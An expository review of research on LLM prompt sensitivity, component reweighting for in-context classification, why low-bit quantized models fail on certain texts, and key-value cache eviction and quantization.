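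On five tasks with Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.80 when only the examples changed and 0.57 between pairs of templates that were nearly identical but gave very different results. It fell to 0.34 between unrelated templates, and on BoolQ the two sets of top-five components hardly overlapped. A component that works well with one prompt therefore can't be relied on after the prompt is completely reworded.

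Chang and colleagues don't establish why a line break does so much harm. The line break may change the size of the components' contributions more than it changes which labels they rank first. A component's accuracy depends only on which label it ranks first, but the full model's answer also depends on the size of each component's contribution.

Good components appear early in training. Across 32 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, the best component on AGNews soon reached good accuracy and stayed there, while the full model's accuracy fluctuated. The components that were best early on were not the best at the end, so the early accuracy did not come from a few fixed components learning the task first. Pythia did poorly on the harder tasks throughout, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for them.

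### Reweighting the components

If some components help and others hurt, adding them with equal weight may not be the best choice. Component reweighting gives each one an adjustable weight:

*logits = Σ wⱼ gⱼ*

In an invented example, a model has three components and picks the right answer when their contributions add up to a positive number. The contributions are +1.0, +0.5 and −2.0, which sum to −0.5, so the model is wrong. Halving the weight of the third component changes its contribution to −1.0 and the sum to +0.5, so the model is right.

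In the real method, all the weights start at 1. Chang and colleagues took 24 labelled examples, put three or four in the prompt and used the rest to train the weights, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The LLM stays frozen and needs to process the training examples only once. They can then save the contributions and learn the weights in under a minute on an ordinary processor.

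The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks. Calibration, a simpler method, learns one correction per label to offset the model's bias towards some answers. Like reweighting, it uses three or four examples in the prompt and trains on the rest.

| Model | 3–4 examples in prompt | All 24 in prompt | Calibration | Component reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.2% | 63.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
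| Llama-2-13B | 69.7% | 73.5% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 75.0% | 72.7% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.3% | 77.9% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

On Llama-2-7B, reweighting beat putting all 24 examples in the prompt by 6.0 points. Most of the gain came from AGNews, SST-2 and MNLI (which tests whether one sentence follows from another). On AGNews, reweighting raised accuracy from 71.1% to 88.1% and cut the standard deviation across prompts from 20.0 to 2.1. On three of the other tasks, it made almost no difference or did slightly worse.

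Calibration alone achieves about two thirds of the 6.0-point gain, which suggests that a bias towards certain labels causes much of the problem. Reweighting's lead over calibration is statistically significant on all four models, but it is only half a point on Llama-3-8B. The 5.1-point gain over 24 examples on Mistral also looks better than it is, because Mistral did worse with 24 examples than with four.

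The method works only for classification tasks with single-token labels, since Chang and colleagues decompose the output at just one position. They did not compare it with fine-tuning. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for a related text classification method, which learns one number per attention head. With few training examples, this method could beat LoRA, a popular lightweight form of fine-tuning, while training 200 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

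### Prompt sensitivity in newer models

Larger models and more training have not clearly solved the problem. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues in which the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat varied slightly more across prompts than the 7-billion one. *Prompt Lexical Sensitivity* (Liang, 2026) also reports that larger models were more sensitive to wording. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, doesn't reliably help either. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that tuned models were often more sensitive than their base models.

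In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several open models on questions with typos, stray spaces, added text or new wording. None was meant to change the right answer. They took the most harmful change of each kind and averaged the losses over six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.6 points, GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) lost 5.1, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.5. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss on the most harmful typing errors only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

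Part of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared the usual automatic scoring with a second LLM that judged whether each answer was correct. For Google's Gemma-2, the standard deviation of its scores on a science test across 12 prompt templates fell from 0.28 with automatic scoring to 0.005 with the LLM judge. The automatic method compared the probabilities of fixed answer options, much as Chang's experiments do, so the criticism may partly apply to them, although the examples in Chang's prompts show the model which label words to use.

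These two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hua and colleagues tested LLM-paraphrased templates, and Romanou and colleagues also found such paraphrases nearly harmless for most models, though typos and odd spacing did more damage. A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. When people graded a sample of the answers Hua and colleagues collected, all 12 templates gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of questions and differed on the rest. Sadrieh similarly found that 54% of the variation in individual results came from how a particular template interacted with a particular question, which no single template can fix.

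Chang's homepage mentions an interest in making models less sensitive to prompts through "targeted weight updates informed by the activation patterns", but it listed no paper on this in March 2026. Sadrieh has tried a different kind of weight update. When a model trains on several phrasings of the same question, 57% of its trainable weights are pushed in opposite directions by at least two phrasings. Sadrieh's two methods resolve these conflicts before each update. In fully fine-tuned models, they nearly halved the variation on individual questions, with little loss of overall accuracy.

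## Why compressed models fail on certain inputs

LLMs usually store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes. Quantization to 3 bits cuts this to about 26 gigabytes, but each weight can then take only eight values, or sixteen at 4 bits. In the simplest version, a group of 64 or 128 weights shares an evenly spaced scale. If the weights in a group run from −0.7 to 0.7, the 3-bit scale has steps of 0.2, and a weight of 0.33 rounds to 0.3.

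This rounding worsens a model's predictions on some texts far more than on others. With 3-bit weights, Llama3-8B's perplexity on 10,000 web texts rose from 9.57 to 12.13, but on 1,000 of the worst-affected texts it rose from 5.62 to 10.68. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, investigated how those texts differ from others.

### Different methods fail on the same texts

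The team compressed Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama3-70B to 3 and 4 bits, using four methods that quantize the weights and leave the activations in 16 bits. GPTQ rounds weights one at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. AWQ rescales the weights to protect those that multiply large activations. NormalFloat spaces its values unevenly to suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. EfficientQAT, which they could test only on the Llama models, trains the model further with the rounding in place.

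The texts came from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages, and each was 512 tokens long. The error on a text *x* is the rise in its negative log-likelihood (NLL), the same average of −log *P* as in the memorization loss, here over the whole text:

*error(x) = NLL(x; quantized model) − NLL(x; original model)*

An error of 1 means that the probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.7 on (geometric) average.

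When two compressed versions of the same model were compared, their errors had an average correlation of 0.82 over 50 pairs, ranging from 0.52 to 0.98. Qwen2.5-7B was the least consistent model, with an average of 0.66. Errors also correlated for Llama3-70B on scientific papers (0.69) and mathematical web pages (0.89). The compression methods round weights in very different ways, so they are unlikely to fail on the same texts by accident. Chang and colleagues inferred that the original model largely determines which texts its compressed versions will handle poorly.

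### How a small residual stream could lead to large errors

Earlier researchers had attributed such failures to large activations. An activation multiplies a weight, so it also multiplies the weight's rounding error. Chang and colleagues therefore measured the length of the residual stream just before the FFN in each original model and averaged it over the tokens of a text.

They found that texts with smaller streams had larger errors, the opposite of what they had expected. In the final layer, the correlation between stream length and error, averaged over the 3-bit methods, was −0.66 for Qwen2.5-7B, −0.76 for Llama3-8B, −0.78 for Mistral-12B and −0.80 for Llama3-70B.

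Their explanation depends on RMSNorm, a step that rescales the stream before the FFN reads it:

*RMSNorm(z) = (z ÷ RMS(z)) ⊙ γ, where RMS(z) = √((z₁² + … + z_d²) ÷ d)*

Here *z* is the stream's vector at one position, *d* is its number of entries, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The scaling weights *γ* are learned in training, and all four methods leave them in 16 bits. Dividing by RMS(*z*) gives every vector the same length, √*d*. Vectors therefore differ in length after RMSNorm only because *γ* shrinks some entries more than others.

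In a toy stream with four entries and *γ* = (1, 1, 1, 0.1), dividing by the RMS and multiplying by *γ* can reverse which of two vectors is longer. The vector (1, 1, 1, 9) has a length of 9.17, nearly all of it from the last entry. Dividing by its RMS of 4.58 gives (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96), and multiplying by *γ* cuts the last entry to 0.20, which leaves a length of only 0.43. The vector (1, 1, 1, 2) starts with a length of 2.65 but ends with 1.32, because less of its length comes from the entry that *γ* shrinks.

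Chang and colleagues call this the reversal effect. If quantization raises all four of a neuron's weights by 0.1, the neuron's sum is off by 0.09 for the first vector and 0.24 for the second. The FFN adds its inaccurate output to the stream, which later layers take as input, and the errors build up.

Real streams have a few very large entries, or outliers, and *γ* tends to be smallest for the largest of them. In layer 60 of Llama3-70B, the weight for the largest outlier is 0.020, while the median weight is 0.195. Texts with large errors had fewer or weaker outliers in the upper layers, which explains their shorter streams. The suppression varies, though, and in Mistral-12B *γ* enlarges some outliers other than the largest.

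Most of the evidence for this chain is correlational. In the upper layers of all four models, the badly affected texts had smaller vectors before RMSNorm and larger ones after it. In most upper layers, the size of an FFN's input had a correlation above 0.6 with the error in its output. But Chang and colleagues did not change the stream's length or *γ* to see whether the errors changed too. A larger input also makes the correct output larger, so a larger absolute error need not be a larger relative one. Still, the same error matters more when the FFN adds it to a small stream, which may partly explain why the compressed models do badly on these texts.

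### Restoring parts of the original model

To find where the errors arise, the researchers first applied early decoding to the residual stream in the upper half of the layers. In the original Mistral-12B, the badly affected texts were harder to predict than a control set until about layer 36 of 40, where their NLL dropped sharply. Predictions for these texts depend heavily on the last few layers, so the residual stream has to stay accurate through more of the network. In the quantized model, these predictions began to diverge from the original model's at around layer 33.

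Most of the divergence came from errors already in the stream when it reached those last layers, not from the layers' own imprecise weights. When the researchers restored the last seven layers to 16 bits, perplexity on the affected texts fell only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 in the original model.

They then used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. For each affected text, they saved the original model's activations and inserted some of them into the quantized model's run throughout the upper half of the layers.

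In these four models, each neuron computes two numbers from the FFN's input, and the model multiplies them. One is the gate, which controls how much of the neuron's signal passes, and the other is called the up value. The table gives perplexity on the badly affected texts for 3-bit AWQ.

| Model | Original | 3-bit | FFN outputs restored | Gates restored | Up values restored | Attention outputs restored |
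|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.42 | 12.26 | 9.73 | 10.20 | 12.64 | 11.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.62 | 10.68 | 5.95 | 6.42 | 9.97 | 9.27 |
| Mistral-12B | 5.60 | 8.67 | 6.05 | 6.13 | 12.49 | 7.61 |
| Llama3-70B | 2.66 | 5.25 | 2.73 | 2.94 | 3.24 | 4.73 |

Restoring the gates alone removed between 73% and 89% of the added perplexity. Restoring the up values, which Chang and colleagues call ineffective, removed 78% of it in Llama3-70B, though doing so was ineffective in the three smaller models. Restoring attention removed between 20% and 40%, an effect they describe as marginal.

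Accurate gates are therefore enough to undo most of the damage, but the gates mostly went wrong because the vectors reaching them were already inaccurate, not because of their own weights. Llama3-8B with 3-bit NormalFloat had a perplexity of 11.02. Restoring the gate weights to 16 bits only lowered it to 10.45, while correcting the gates' inputs lowered it to 6.53, almost as far as correcting their outputs did.

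These interventions support the idea that errors accumulate in the stream, but they don't test the reversal effect. They also limit how much of the damage can come from rounding errors in the last layers, where stream length predicts the error best.

### Rare texts were not hit hardest

Earlier studies had found that compression particularly harms rare kinds of data. Chang and colleagues took the texts on which compression badly affected Mistral-12B and Llama3-70B and sorted them into 24 topics. All 24 topics appeared in both models' sets, and none made up more than 12% of either set. They also read the texts and found nothing unusual about them.

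They also treated a text as rare if the original Llama3-70B predicted it poorly. With 3-bit AWQ, texts with an NLL of at least 4 had an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.67 for those with an NLL of at most 1. On PopQA, a set of 14,000 factual questions, 3-bit Mistral-12B lost more than ten points of accuracy on moderately popular subjects and lost the least on the most obscure and most famous ones.

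Part of this pattern may come from how the damage is measured. A model can't lose accuracy on a question it already answers wrongly, and its predictions have less room to worsen on a text it already predicts badly. The results show that quantization can harm performance on common material, but they don't show that rare material is safe.

### A different kind of failure at 2 bits

Chang and colleagues left out 2-bit models because their methods broke down there, with perplexities above 1,000. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. They cite the reversal effect as one of the deeper explanations of quantization failure, but call the existing insights "fragmented" because these don't explain why performance collapses between 4 and 2 bits.

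Zhou and colleagues mainly tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could complete simple facts after GPTQ quantization. When the 4-bit model was wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top five. In the 2-bit model, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands. More than 30% of the 2-bit model's gates received an input with the wrong sign, which can switch a neuron on when it should be off. The researchers conclude that 4-bit models still process information normally but with accumulated noise, whereas in 2-bit models the parts themselves stop working.

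Their 4-bit results fit the patching experiments well. Keeping Llama's first two layers at 8 bits recovered 67.9% of the facts that the 4-bit model had lost, while Chang and colleagues had gained little by restoring the last layers. In Llama, much of the damage seems to begin in the early layers and carry forward, but in Qwen3 and Gemma 2 it built up more evenly across the layers. The recovery figure covers only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, so it doesn't show whether the repair made the model lose any others.

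Zhou and colleagues did not test the reversal effect, but their results show why a rise in NLL is an incomplete measure of harm, a limitation Chang and colleagues acknowledge. With 3-bit weights, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.4% to 49.1%, while its score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 56.8% to 10.2%.

### Compressing the key-value cache

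Besides its weights, an LLM needs memory for a key-value (KV) cache. For every token so far, each attention head stores a key, which helps determine how much the head attends to the token, and a value, which is the information the head passes on. The cache therefore grows with the text. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OjaKV* that Llama-3.1-8B needs about 16 gigabytes of cache for four prompts of 32,000 tokens each, roughly as much memory as its weights take up at 16 bits each.

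Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can produce over 10,000 tokens for one mathematics question. Eviction shrinks the key-value (KV) cache by permanently deleting less important tokens. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (Chang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines which tokens a model can do without. Many methods keep the tokens that recently received the most attention, but an attention head's output also depends on the tokens' values.

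A few values have an unusually large range between their highest and lowest entries. When the researchers evicted these values, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 14.3%, 38.9 points below its accuracy under random eviction with the same amount of cache. The model often re-examined the question endlessly without reaching an answer. This is direct evidence that these values matter, but it is still a hypothesis that they help a model move from one reasoning step to the next.

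The team's method, VASE, reserves part of the cache for tokens with large values and fills the rest at random, favouring tokens that received more attention. Random choice gives tokens that would fall just below a strict cutoff some chance of being kept, which leaves a more varied sample of the text. On GSM8K, reserving space for large values raised the accuracy of an attention-based method from 64.3% to as much as 80.5%, and random choice added another 4.7 points.

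Using VASE with about a quarter of the full cache, Qwen3-14B averaged 65.8% on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The best earlier eviction method, R-KV, averaged 60.9%, though R-KV did better on the science questions. The full cache averaged 72.3%, so shrinking it still clearly reduced accuracy. In one test, a slightly less accurate variant of VASE generated text about three times as fast as the full cache.

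The same large values are a problem for quantization. When a method gives each value vector its own *b*-bit scale, the size of a step is

*step = (largest entry − smallest entry) ÷ (2ᵇ − 1)*

Value vectors that span a wide range are rounded more coarsely, and Chang and colleagues confirmed that range and rounding error rise together in Qwen3-4B. This differs from the 2025 result because the method rounds the value vectors directly, with no RMSNorm between their size and the error. The team suggests keeping the large values at higher precision and compressing the rest, but has not tested this.
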